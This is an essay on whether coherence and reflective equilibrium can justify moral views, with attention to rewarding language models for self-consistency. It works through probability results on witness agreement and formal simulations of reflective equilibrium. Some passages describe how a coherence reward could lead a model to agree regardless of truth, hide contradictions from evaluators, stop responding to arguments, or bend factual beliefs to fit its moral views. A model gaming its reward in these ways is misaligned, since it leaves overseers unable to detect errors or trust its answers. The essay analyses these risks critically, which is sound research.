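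These conditions can hold together. Suppose both witnesses say yes 40% of the time if Steve did it and 10% of the time if he did not, while each is the only one to say yes 20% of the time in either case. A lone yes then leaves the probability that Steve did it at 10%, and two yeses raise it to 31%. So probability theory does not refute coherentism outright. But the example works only because I stipulated that two yeses are four times likelier when the claim is true. In a review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, published under the same title, Huemer (2006) concedes that it is unclear how a coherentist could justify such an assumption.

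### Does more coherence mean a higher probability?

Lewis's example of the witnesses shows that agreement sometimes raises the probability of a claim. A developer who uses coherence as a score needs a general rule that the more coherent of two sets of claims is more likely to be true. Philosophers call a measure of coherence "truth conducive" if it satisfies this rule.

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making beliefs more coherent doesn't make them more likely to be true. They imagine a detective who has good evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding the twin makes the detective's beliefs fit together better, but it also adds a claim that could be false, and a set of claims can't be more probable than a smaller set it contains.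 Similarly, if a model adds the principle that one may not use a person as a mere means, its view of the footbridge version of the trolley problem becomes more coherent but, by this reasoning, less probable.

The argument ignores how the detective came by the new belief. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that one should compare the probabilities after taking the reports into account. Suppose one witness says that Steve did it, which raises the probability of that claim from 10% to 31%. Another independent witness, just as credible, says that Steve did it and had a gun, a claim with a prior probability of 8%. Given both reports, the probability that both claims are true is about 57%, so the detective now believes more than before with less risk of error.

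This reply leaves open whether any measure of coherence is truth conducive once the reports are in. One of many candidates, the overlap measure, divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Another, proposed by Tomoji Shogenji in 1999, divides the same probability by the product of the claims' separate probabilities. If two witnesses both say "Steve", the overlap measure gives 1 and Shogenji's gives 10. If both say "Steve, Martin or David", the overlap measure still gives 1 because the agreement is total, but Shogenji's falls to 3.3 because agreement on a vague claim is less striking.

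Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, proved that no informative measure works even for two witnesses who say the same thing. In his set-up each witness is either perfectly reliable or a pure guesser, and nobody knows which. A guesser asserts a claim as often as its prior probability would suggest. Let h be the prior probability of the claim and r the probability that a given witness is reliable. After two matching reports, the probability of the claim is

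(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

If r is 10%, two reports of "Steve", with h at 10%, make the claim 33% likely, while two reports of "Steve, Martin or David", with h at 30%, make it 45% likely. If r is 50%, the order reverses and the figures are 93% and 89%. Guessers rarely agree on a single name, so specific agreement is a good sign that the witnesses are reliable, but a specific claim also starts out less probable. Which effect is larger depends on r, so a measure that ranks either pair of reports as more coherent will be wrong for some value of r. The overlap measure avoids this error by giving both pairs the same score, but that score doesn't help us decide which pair to believe.

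It may seem unfair to compare claims that start out with different probabilities. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, whose own impossibility result appeared in a 2003 book, hold the starting point fixed. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, compare two sets of three claims, each with a 5% prior probability of being entirely true. Independent witnesses report every claim. The sets differ in how the remaining 95% is spread:

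| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| All true, after reports 10 times likelier if true | 61% | 65% |
| All true, after reports 2 times likelier if true | 17% | 15% |

With good witnesses the second set is more likely to be true, and with poor witnesses the first is. The order switches when a witness is five times more likely to report a claim if it is true than if it is false. Coherence is supposed to depend only on the claims, so a measure that ranks one set above the other must do so however reliable the witnesses are. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that some pairs of sets can't be ranked by coherence. Olsson points out that giving the two sets equal scores would also avoid the contradiction.

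Both results assume that the witnesses' reports are conditionally independent and individually credible, and that coherence depends only on the probabilities of what the witnesses say. Huemer questions the last assumption. If one witness says the same thing twice, the contents match as well as if two witnesses had each said it once, but only the second case looks like coherence that could justify anything. He also thinks a fair comparison should fix the prior probability of every individual claim. In the table, the average prior of a single claim is 28% in the first set and 42% in the second, so Huemer would not accept it as a fair test. With his extra condition, the proofs no longer work. Olsson worries in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that holding more and more factors fixed makes the link between coherence and truth trivial.

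I find the impossibility results less damaging than their name suggests. They rule out a guarantee, but a training signal only has to be right more often than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which higher coherence usually came with higher probability, for almost every established measure of coherence. But those simulations compared reports that meet Lewis's conditions, which a language model has trouble meeting.

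### One model, many answers

When a developer asks a model about the footbridge in twenty wordings, all twenty answers come from the same parameters, which pretraining fitted to the same text. If the text led the model to a mistaken view, the mistake will probably turn up in most of the answers. Even if we already know whether the claim is true, the first answer therefore tells us a lot about the second, so the answers are not conditionally independent. Asking about different cases does not remove this dependence, because a model may have learned its verdicts on the footbridge and the surgeon from authors who derived both from one principle. Human memory has a similar weakness. In discussing Olsson's book, Huemer notes that someone who seems to remember one thing is more likely to seem to remember others that fit it.

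Agreement can still be evidence when reports are partly dependent, but even a little dependence can weaken it considerably. If there is a 10% chance that the second and third witnesses copied the first, three yeses give a probability of about 69% instead of 88%. If the chance of copying is 50%, the probability falls to 41%. A single model's answers to rewordings of one question are probably closer to copies than to independent reports, though random sampling and changes of wording introduce some variation.

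Training for agreement makes matters worse. The evidential value of any observation depends on one ratio:

P(observation if the claim is true) / P(observation if the claim is false)

If three independent witnesses are each right 80% of the time, the chance that all three say yes is 0.8³, or 51.2%, if Steve did it, and 0.2³, or 0.8%, if he did not. Three yeses are therefore 64 times as likely if he did it. But if a developer has rewarded three answers for matching until they always match, they will match whether or not the claim is true, so the match is no evidence for the claim.

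The verdict on which the answers agree may still be worth something. How much depends on how training produced the agreement:

| How the three yeses arose | Chance if true | Chance if false | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent answers, left alone | 51.2% | 0.8% | 88% |
| Three independent answers, then trained to follow the majority | 89.6% | 10.4% | 49% |
| Two answers trained to follow the other one | 80% | 20% | 31% |
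| All three trained towards yes, whatever the facts | 100% | 100% | 10% |

In the second row, we can infer from the three final yeses only that at least two of the original answers were yes. Training has removed the difference between a narrow majority and a unanimous one. In the last row, we can infer nothing about the original answers. A coherence reward can produce even this extreme result if "yes" is the easier answer to give consistently, perhaps because it goes with a simple principle such as minimising deaths.

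A coherence filter need not do this damage. Suppose the developer questions fresh groups of three independent witnesses until one group is unanimous, and changes nobody's answer. If that group says yes, the probability that the claim is true is still 88%, because a unanimous yes is still 64 times more likely when the claim is true. But if the developer keeps looking until a group unanimously says yes, that agreement is no longer evidence for the claim. Selection is therefore harmless as long as it doesn't favor either verdict and the original answers were independent. A reward for coherence changes the answers themselves, and a single model's answers aren't independent even without the reward.

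Some defenders of coherence methods would say that false answers are harder than true ones for a pretrained model to fit together. If so, even coherence produced by training would appear more often with true answers, and the ratio would exceed 1. The arithmetic of agreement can't show whether it does, so the question has to be tested by experiment.

Training for coherence also removes contradictions that evaluators could use to find errors. A model that accepts all four trolley claims must be wrong about at least one, whether or not its beliefs are independent, so an evaluator knows to examine its answers on that question more closely. Training may remove the contradiction by correcting the false claim or by changing a true one to match it, and afterwards the evaluator can't tell from the model's answers which happened.

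### Finding other witnesses

The obvious remedy is to ask models trained separately by different developers. Their random starting points, instructions and human raters differ, and so do some of their faults. In Huang's tests, for instance, the form of a question biased different models in different ways. If two models with different biases agree across several forms of a question, the form is less likely to explain their agreement.

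But the models have read many of the same books and websites, and some developers train new models partly on the output of older ones, which comes close to copying in Lewis's sense. Adding more models does not remove this problem. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that every report comes from one shared source, and that the reports are otherwise independent. The probability that the claim is true is 69% after three yeses and 70% after four, but only about 50% after ten. It falls because ten independent witnesses who each say yes to a true claim 80% of the time would all say yes only 11% of the time, so ten yeses in a row suggest a shared source.

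Agreement among models is also limited as evidence if they only report the balance of opinion in their training text. Suppose human writing on some moral question is four times as likely to favour a claim if the claim is true as if it is false. A single model might misread the balance of opinion, and consulting many models would correct for that. But even an unlimited number of models that all read the text perfectly could raise the probability of a claim from 10% to at most 31%, because the text itself supports no more than that. If the text would favour the claim equally often whether it was true or false, the probability would stay at 10%.

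Models can do more than report opinions. A model can find a proof that no one had written down, and a proof checker can confirm it without relying on anyone's opinion. In philosophy, this helps only with the logical part of the work. When models judge the plausibility of conflicting claims, they rely on judgments learned largely from the same people's writing.

Developers could reduce the overlap by training models on separate bodies of text, such as different philosophical traditions, and withholding each model's output from the others. Human philosophers' views would be useful additional evidence, although philosophers also read one another. On questions with known answers, a developer can estimate how dependent two models are by measuring how often they make the same mistake. The estimate may not carry over to ethics, where nobody can count the mistakes. It would also be sensible to keep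 some comparisons between models out of training. If a developer rewards one model for agreeing with itself but never for agreeing with a second model, agreement between the two can still be evidence, although their shared training text limits its strength.

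## What does reflective equilibrium add, and does widening it answer the objection?

Lewis's witnesses only report what they saw. Someone thinking about the footbridge can also re-examine a judgment, ask what led to it, and withdraw it. Reflective equilibrium is a method built on this kind of revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, by Carl Knight, describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Its defenders think that revision makes the result more credible than mere agreement would. Critics answer that a person who corrects opinions only by other opinions may make them more consistent but keep the same mistakes.

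### From logic to justice

Nelson Goodman described the procedure in 1955, before it had a name, to explain what justifies a rule of inference. He held that a rule is acceptable if it agrees with the particular inferences we accept, and that we should give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. But people accept bad inferences. Many gamblers think that black is due after a run of red, and a rule to that effect would fit the inferences they accept. Norman Daniels, in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, suggests a more generous reading of Goodman, on which the gamblers must also consider the standards that logicians have worked out.

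John Rawls had already tried something similar for ethics in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), which begins with whose judgments should count. A competent judge has at least normal intelligence, knows the relevant facts, is open to reasons, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were his own. Such a person's judgments are "considered" if they follow careful inquiry, feel certain, are stable across occasions and judges, and bring the judge no punishment or gain. Rawls left out judgments about hypothetical cases, which would have excluded the trolley problem. He also left out judgments reached by consciously applying an ethical principle, because testing the principle against them would be circular.

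Rawls's next step was to find an "explication", a set of principles that would lead any competent person to the same verdict in each case. The principles mostly had to fit the judgments, though he allowed that a good principle could sometimes show that a group of judgments was mistaken. His 1971 book named the method and made revision in both directions central to it. In 1979, Daniels worked out the account of its wide version that most philosophers now use.

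### The footbridge, step by step

Harvard University's *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a philosophy course, describes the narrow method as a series of steps: collecting initial judgments, filtering them, proposing principles, revising something wherever judgments and principles conflict, and repeating.

Suppose a student, Maya, starts with five judgments. Three are familiar: one may divert the trolley, one may not push the man off the footbridge, and the surgeon may not kill the patient for organs. Her fourth is that one may divert the trolley even if the side track loops back towards the five, so that they survive only because the body of the person on the side track stops it. Her fifth is that one may not divert it if that person is her brother.

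The filter keeps only considered judgments, and it now also excludes judgments people make while upset or frightened, so Maya sets aside her judgment about her brother.

She first proposes the principle that one may never kill an innocent person. This fits her judgments about the footbridge and the surgeon but forbids diverting the trolley. She is more confident about diverting than about the principle, so she changes the principle to say that one may not use a person's body as a means of saving others. In doing so she gives up claim (c), that the side track and the footbridge do not differ. But the new principle forbids diverting in the looped-track case. She keeps the principle, because it explains so much else, and withdraws her judgment that diverting is permissible in that case. Her judgments and principle now agree, so she has reached a narrow equilibrium.

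Another student might have kept the judgment about the loop and changed the principle again. The handout lists three ways to decide: pick arbitrarily, make the change that seems most plausible, or make the change that really is most plausible. An arbitrary choice justifies nothing. Maya can only try to do the third by doing the second, so the result depends heavily on how things seem to her. The handout does set one standard that doesn't depend on her, which is that a conflict requires revision whether or not she notices it. Otherwise she could reach equilibrium by being careless.

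To widen the equilibrium, Maya studies the rival principle that one should minimise deaths, together with the arguments for it. In one argument, the six people in the footbridge case choose a rule before any of them knows who will be on the bridge. Each has a one in six chance of dying if the rule permits pushing and a five in six chance if it forbids pushing, so all six would apparently choose to permit it. But by the same reasoning, six people who did not know which of them would need an organ would let the surgeon kill. Maya has to either give up her judgment about the surgeon or explain why such a choice is a poor way to decide what is right.

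Maya might say that it treats six lives as if they were one person's gamble. To defend that, she needs a background theory of what persons are and why the boundaries between them matter, and that theory will have rivals of its own. She may end up with her old view or a very different one. Judith Jarvis Thomson had long held that a bystander may divert the trolley, but in 2008 she argued that he may not.

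### What exactly is wider?

In Rawls's narrow version of reflective equilibrium, a person considers only principles that match her existing judgments, apart from minor discrepancies. In the wide version, she considers every principle to which she might plausibly conform her judgments, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this and compared his theory of justice with only a few familiar alternatives.

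Daniels describes wide equilibrium as coherence among a person's considered judgments, moral principles and background theories, which include theories of the person and of the role of morality in society. According to the Harvard handout, he lets the non-moral theories change in the process too, which Rawls never explicitly mentions. Background theories also rest on further theories, so nearly all of philosophy is included, according to the same handout.

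Narrow equilibrium mainly describes the outlook a person already has, though it can produce surprises. In Daniels's example, a person who thinks that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race notices that everybody ages, so a policy that treats the old and the young differently throughout their lives need not treat any person worse than another. Rawls compared narrow equilibrium with finding the grammar behind a native speaker's sentences. A linguist doesn't ask whether the speaker ought to have a different grammar, but in ethics that is the question people care about. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, finds it plausible that philosophers moved to the wide version partly to head off the complaint that the method is conservative.

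Adding theories would achieve little if Maya made them up to suit her verdicts. Suppose she defends her principle about using people with a theory that persons are inviolable, and her only reason for accepting the theory is her judgment that one may not push the man. The theory then gives the principle no support beyond what the footbridge judgment already gave it. Daniels therefore proposes an independence constraint, which requires some nontrivial part of the judgments that constrain the background theories to be separate from those that constrain the principles. Maya would do better with a theory of persons that she had tested on cases of memory loss and brain injury. If that theory also favoured her principle, it would give the principle further support.

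Daniels compares this with how scientists tell a law from an accidental generalisation. Every coin in a drawer may be silver, but nothing else in physics or chemistry gives a reason to expect the next coin to be silver. A moral principle could likewise fit all of Maya's cases by accident. In his essay, reprinted in *Justice and Justification* (1996), Daniels makes the constraint a large part of his answer to the charge that reflective equilibrium is moral intuitionism in disguise.

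The constraint is hard to apply, however. The handout raises the question of what "constrain" means, since once a principle fits all of Maya's judgments, every one of them seems to constrain it. Michael DePaul thinks the constraint is unnecessary, because a person could expose accidental generalisations by considering enough cases. More cases would help, but they would not reveal a bias in all of Maya's verdicts. A theory supported by something other than those verdicts might reveal it.

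### Judgments with no credibility to start with

Richard Brandt, an American utilitarian, objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that a person's confidence in a moral judgment corresponds to its credibility. If the initial judgments have no credibility, they are like witnesses whose separate reports are worthless, and fitting them together produces a coherent fiction.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks the justification comes from the process, in which people learn more about their judgments and perhaps modify them. Knight's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone who has gone through this process typically has a more credible view than someone who has a few contradictory opinions and doesn't know the alternatives. That seems right about most people. But Maya corrects some judgments by relying on others, and this improves her views only if those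 other judgments were credible to begin with.

Defenders have also compared considered judgments with scientific observations, which count as evidence even though scientists can reject some of them for theoretical reasons. Scientists can explain how an object causes an observer to see it, but there is no accepted account of how the wrongness of pushing a man could cause Maya to judge it wrong. Defenders reply that mathematics and logic lack such a causal account too. The reply has some force, although mathematicians agree with each other far more than moral philosophers do and can check a proof line by line.

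The best-known defence is that any rival method must also rely on considered judgments. DePaul calls reflective equilibrium "the only rational game in town" for the moral theorist. Brandt proposed instead to choose moral principles using desires that have survived as much criticism as possible from facts and logic alone, a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. Daniels answers, in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that the same upbringing and institutions that bias people's moral judgments also shape their desires. Facts and logic can't remove that bias, because a desire to avoid some group of people, for instance, may involve no false belief or fallacy.

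This is a good reply to Brandt, but it only compares the two methods, and both could fail. It also has to work against each rival separately, and Knight mentions several, including R. M. Hare's attempt to base ethics on the logic of moral language.

Baumberger and Brun (2021), in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, concede more to Brandt. On their account, reflective equilibrium requires that enough of the resulting commitments have some credibility apart from their coherence. They also want the position to balance a conservative pull from a person's initial commitments against a progressive pull from aims such as having a good theory. The credibility requirement brings reflective equilibrium into line with the probability results about witnesses, but reflective equilibrium still needs an account of where a moral judgment gets its credibility.

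### Starting from abhorrent judgments

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) asked what happens to a person who follows the method flawlessly from a terrible starting point. A calm, informed and disinterested person might be confident that morality requires killing people at random. Rawls's filter excludes judgments only because of the conditions in which they are made, whatever their content, so this judgment passes. If the person holds it firmly enough, they will revise their principles and theories to fit it, and it will survive into equilibrium. Kelly and McGrath think the person's conclusion is still unreasonable. One remedy would be to admit only judgments that are already justified at the start.

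Most defenders of the method reject that remedy. They argue that people should decide what counts as justified with all the relevant theories in view, so filtering judgments beforehand would prejudge the inquiry. *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt 2022) argues that judgments need no preselection, and *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (Knight 2006) would at least drop the requirement of confidence. Knight's encyclopedia entry gives a good reason to keep hesitant judgments. A person with far-right commitments may also feel some half-formed attraction to equality, and the filter would remove it even though it might have led them to better views.

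Knight compares the random killer to a scientist with an unshakable belief in creationism. Such a scientist can follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable findings, yet nobody concludes that the procedure is worthless. The comparison is a fair defence of using reflective equilibrium but a weaker defence of trusting its results, because the creationist's colleagues can point to fossils and radiometric dates that don't depend on anyone's convictions.

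Scanlon, by contrast, more candidly says that even if someone has searched for equilibrium conscientiously, we don't have to think they are justified in accepting the resulting principles. We can examine their starting judgments and find them unreasonable. That means equilibrium isn't sufficient for justification, and people have to use their own moral judgment to tell good equilibria from bad ones. A developer who could reliably tell which of a model's starting judgments are reasonable would already have some of the missing correct answers.

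### Too many equilibria, too little guidance

People with less extreme starting points can also end up far apart. Widening ought to reduce the distance, since everyone would then consider the same rival theories and arguments. Rawls seems to have expected in 1971 that people might converge on one wide equilibrium containing his theory of justice. But by 1993 he had concluded that people who reason freely will go on holding different comprehensive views, because moral questions are complex, the evidence is uncertain and people's experience varies. He looked instead for a limited political agreement that each person could accept for different reasons.

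When two people reach different equilibria, Scanlon recommends comparing how they got there. They may have started with different judgments, considered different principles, or made different revisions when judgments and principles conflicted, and one of them may have made a worse decision. If neither did, he is willing to say that both views are justified. This need not lead to relativism, since two detectives with different evidence can both be justified in their conclusions even though only one has named the murderer. But it is disappointing for anyone who hoped the method would show which view is correct.

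The same person might also reach different equilibria depending on the order in which she met the arguments. Knight cites a 2015 experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found that the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Knight replies that a reasoner can add this finding to her background theories and compensate for it.

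Replies of that kind lead some critics to call the method empty, because a defender can add any objection, such as one from psychology or evolution, to the list of things to consider. Peter Singer finds the wide version "close to vacuous", and Joseph Raz thinks it amounts to the usual philosophical argument about the merits of various theories. Scanlon largely agrees but points out that the method does not let anyone declare a class of judgments justified before the process begins or bar a class of judgments from it. So it is incompatible with Brandt's attempt to leave out moral judgments and with any attempt to treat some of them as beyond revision.

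That shows the method has content, but it doesn't help Maya decide about the looped track. With the narrow version, she had fairly definite instructions but stayed close to her starting opinions. The wide version requires her to consider everything, which frees her from those opinions but leaves her with little guidance on what to conclude.

### Equilibrium for now

Rawls used "equilibrium" for a state that may not last. Maya's judgments and principles agree now, but a new case could upset that agreement. In 1974 Rawls also described a limit, the conception or conceptions that would survive rational consideration of all feasible conceptions and all reasonable arguments. According to the Harvard handout, the method does not assume that anyone will reach a final equilibrium or that there is only one.

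Much of the case for trusting wide equilibrium concerns that limit. A view that had survived every reasonable argument would have an impressive record, even if the random killer's view might survive too. But people only ever reach a temporary equilibrium, which has survived the arguments they happened to encounter, and they can maintain it for years by not encountering new ones. A developer who rewarded a model for keeping its views unchanged would have the same problem, because the model could score well either by holding a position that withstands new arguments or by no longer responding to them.

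### What each version would require of a reward

A developer could build a narrow objective with existing tools. Before training, the model would state its verdicts on many cases and its confidence in each. It would then propose principles. Following Rawls's idea of an explication, the developer would test the principles by giving them to a second model, without the verdicts, and having it judge the same cases. If the second model reproduces 36 of 40 verdicts, the principles score 90%. Some of the cases should be new. Each additional principle should lower the score because, as Rawls remarked, nothing is gained by having a separate principle for each case. This penalty would count against a model that treats footbridges as a special exception.

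The score would also have to give the initial verdicts some weight. Otherwise the model could adopt one crude principle and change every verdict to match. How much weight the initial verdicts should get is a question for formal models of the method. Whatever the weight, the training would only make the outlook the model got from pretraining and later feedback more orderly. That would be useful to a developer who wants to know what principles a model acts on, but it is no reason to expect those principles to be better.

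To train for wide reflective equilibrium, the developer would need to list rival principles with the best arguments for each, and make the model answer those arguments. The choice of list matters because a model that is never shown a good argument against its view has been given no reason to revise it. The developer can't simply reward the model for changing a verdict or for keeping one, because either may be the right response to an argument. The reward also can't depend only on whether the final answers fit together, since they could fit just as well if the model had ignored the argument.

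Somebody therefore has to judge how well the model responded. The expert ratings of arguments that Cooper and colleagues collected are closer to such a judgment than any count of contradictions. But the raters use their own considered judgments when they decide that an objection succeeds. A wide objective would combine a coherence reward with human feedback on reasoning, and most of what makes it wide would come from the feedback.

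### Background theories from the same text

Daniels's constraint concerns which judgments support which theories, so a model could satisfy it even if it learned its theory of persons and its footbridge verdict from the same text. For example, the theory might rest entirely on judgments about cases of memory loss. A developer could check by asking the model to suppose that pushing the man is permissible. If the theory of persons then loses its support, it depended on the footbridge verdict.

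But a theory and a verdict can share an origin, just as two verdicts can. Some writers may have judged the footbridge case by a theory about respect for persons, and others may have adopted the theory because it gave the verdict they liked. The same problem arises for humans, since one upbringing can shape both a person's judgments and her theories. Daniels's constraint does not test for causal independence, so meeting it does not make the theory and the verdict separate witnesses in Lewis's sense.

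Rawls's 1951 rule excluding judgments reached by applying a principle would help here. He dropped it in later versions, according to *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), another Harvard University handout from the same course. A person can at least try to recall whether she applied a principle, but a verdict in a training text seldom comes with a reliable record of how its writer reached it. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, suggests that human philosophers take judgments about cases from the general public, whose verdicts are less likely to reflect a commitment to some theory. A developer could likewise collect verdicts from people who have never studied ethics and keep those verdicts out of the model's training. Their upbringing would still link these people to the culture that produced the text, though less closely than an ethics seminar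 would.

Some background theories have better support, because claims in psychology, economics and physics can be independent of moral judgments even when one model learns them all from the same body of writing. For example, a model learns from text that brain injury can change a person's character, but the text contains that claim because doctors examined patients. A mistaken judgment about the footbridge case would not have produced it. But such claims seldom settle a moral question alone. Daniels emphasises that the background theories behind Rawls's principles, such as his account of free and equal persons, are partly moral. The theories that bear most directly on the footbridge case are therefore most likely to share sources with the judgment about it.

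A coherence reward could distort the empirical theories as well. Suppose a model accepts (b) but finds the argument for minimising deaths hard to answer. It could remove the conflict by ceasing to believe that a man's body would stop a trolley. This would make its views more coherent, so a reward that scored only coherence would reinforce the change. To prevent this, a developer would have to stop the reward from altering factual beliefs, or check those beliefs against outside evidence and penalise the model for changing them to suit its moral views.

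## Can reflective equilibrium be written down as a procedure?

Neither Rawls nor Daniels said how much simplicity a principle must offer to justify giving up a judgment that conflicts with it. A computer program needs a number for that trade-off. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) supplies such a number, partly to answer critics who doubted that the method was definite enough to assess.

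### The score and the search

Their formal model starts from a fixed list of sentences about a topic, including the negation of each, and a fixed set of valid arguments that connect them. An agent's commitments are the sentences it currently accepts. They cannot include both a sentence and its negation, but they may conflict in a way that only an argument reveals, as claims (a) to (d) do. A theory is a fully consistent set of sentences from the same list, called its principles. Its content is everything that follows from the principles, including the principles themselves.

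The score is a weighted sum of three measures, with weights that add up to 1:

Z = αA · account + αS · systematicity + αF · faithfulness

Account is the fit between the theory and the current commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles have many consequences, and faithfulness is higher when more of the agent's starting commitments survive. With n for the number of sentences, not counting negations, the measures are:

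account = 1 − (m / n)²

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / size of content)²

faithfulness = 1 − (k / n)²

Here k is the number of starting commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed. New commitments don't lower faithfulness. The number m is a weighted count of mismatches. A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1, and a consequence of the theory that the agent hasn't accepted adds 0.3. Because of the squares, the first few mismatches lower account only slightly. In a list of ten sentences, one full mismatch lowers account by 0.01, and five lower it by 0.25.

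The procedure first holds the commitments fixed and searches every consistent theory for the one with the highest score. Then it holds that theory fixed and searches every permitted set of commitments. It alternates between these steps until neither changes anything, breaking ties at random. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the procedure always stops. It may stop below the highest possible score, though, because it never changes the theory and the commitments in the same step. They call a state a "full" equilibrium only if it has the highest possible score and its theory implies all the commitments and nothing else.

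The procedure was tested on an artificial topic with seven sentences. In one run, the starting commitments contained a hidden contradiction, and the procedure removed it by dropping the commitment that was hardest to combine with the others. In another, two rival theories did equally well, and the agent's final theory was chosen between them at random. From 500 random starting points, the procedure reached the highest possible score 95% of the time, and three quarters of those end states were full equilibria. When the weights were varied at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

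So the search is good at finding high scores. This is useful to anyone who suspected the method was incoherent, but it doesn't show whether high-scoring views are true, because the formula doesn't include truth.

### One trolley problem, two sets of weights

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, runs the procedure on four sentences about killing one person to save five:

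1. A judge may not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
2. A bystander may divert the trolley onto one person to save five.
3. A bystander may not push a man off the footbridge to save five.
4. One must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

The agent starts by accepting sentences 1, 2 and 3, which are consistent with each other. Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 but contradicts sentence 2. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the procedure ends with sentence 4 as the only principle, and the agent now denies that the bystander may divert the trolley. Thomson reached the same view in 2008.

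The agent could instead have kept all three judgments as separate principles and rejected sentence 4. The table compares the two outcomes, first with Freivogel's weights and then with weights invented for this example: 0.35 for account, 0.05 for systematicity and 0.60 for faithfulness.

| | Adopt 4, reverse 2 | Keep 1, 2 and 3, reject 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 0.75 |
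| Faithfulness | 0.9375 | 1 |
| Score, Freivogel's weights | 0.9938 | 0.9125 |
| Score, invented weights | 0.9625 | 0.9875 |

With the invented weights, the procedure leaves the agent's three judgments unchanged. Compared with that outcome, adopting the principle gains 0.25 of systematicity and loses 0.0625 of faithfulness, so it scores higher unless faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. The procedure's answer to whether the bystander may divert the trolley therefore depends on a ratio that was chosen without using any fact about trolleys or killing.

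Beisbart and colleagues say that the old complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative can't be judged until somebody sets the weights, and they list several ways to set them. One is to look for the weights that give the most plausible results. Another is to let the weights vary with the topic, and a third is to leave them to the agent, at the risk of making the method seem arbitrary. The first option is less scientific than it sounds, because "plausible" here means plausible to philosophers who already have views about the cases. Freivogel chose the weights above by searching for values that often lead to full equilibria, which is a sensible way to get usable simulations but gives no reason to think that simplicity should have a 35% weight in ethics.

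The list of sentences matters at least as much as the weights. Suppose someone adds a fifth sentence, that one may kill a person to save five if and only if this does not use the person as a means. If executing the innocent person and pushing the man both use someone as a means and diverting the trolley doesn't, this principle implies the first three judgments and the denial of sentence 4. An agent who adopts it scores a perfect 1 on all three measures, and no other outcome can score higher, whatever the weights. But a single sentence that joined the three judgments with "and" would also score 1, because the formula counts principles and ignores how complex each one is. Beisbart and colleagues recommend leaving complicated principles off the list. Whoever draws up the list therefore decides which sentences are real principles, and philosophers disagree about that too.

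The model also gives all commitments equal weight, leaving out the confidence that decided Maya's first revision. Beisbart and colleagues say that degrees of confidence would be easy to add, but adding them would again raise Brandt's question of why confidence should count for anything.

### Different starting points

Freivogel mainly asks whether people who begin with different judgments end up closer together. He generated 13,000 random topics of seven sentences, with two random starting positions for each. Just over half of the 26,000 runs led to a full equilibrium, and 77% of those led to only one. The rest could reach different equilibria from the same starting position, depending on how the procedure broke ties. When both starting positions on a topic led to exactly one equilibrium, it was the same one in 27% of cases.

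Complete agreement is a demanding standard, so Freivogel also counted how often two agents' views were compatible, meaning that one person could hold both sets without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% before the procedure to 31% after it. Part of this increase comes merely from agents removing contradictions within their own views. Random starting positions often contradict themselves, and a self-contradictory position is incompatible with every other.

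The weights affect agreement too:

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Both reach the same view | Compatible before | Compatible after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |

Freivogel attributes much of the agreement to systematicity, which leaves agents with fewer theories worth adopting. That seems right, but it limits what the agreement can prove, because two agents who both favour simple theories will tend to agree on a simple theory whether or not it is true.

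Some critics say that the method could justify anything. Freivogel tested this on 30 topics by starting from every possible position, 2,186 for each topic. Typically, 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different equilibria. So the procedure rules out most sets of views. Yet on all 30 topics, every sentence appeared in some equilibrium and its negation in another. Someone who wants to defend a particular claim, such as that pushing is permissible, can expect to find a starting point that leads to it.

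The results also depend on how one models reflection. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, thought it unrealistic to give agents every case at once. Their agents meet one case at a time, as philosophers do when somebody invents a new thought experiment. A case is a string of five yes-or-no features, and a rule is a typical case plus a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an agent's intuition conflicts with its rule, the agent can change the typical case, change the limit, discard the intuition or postpone the case.

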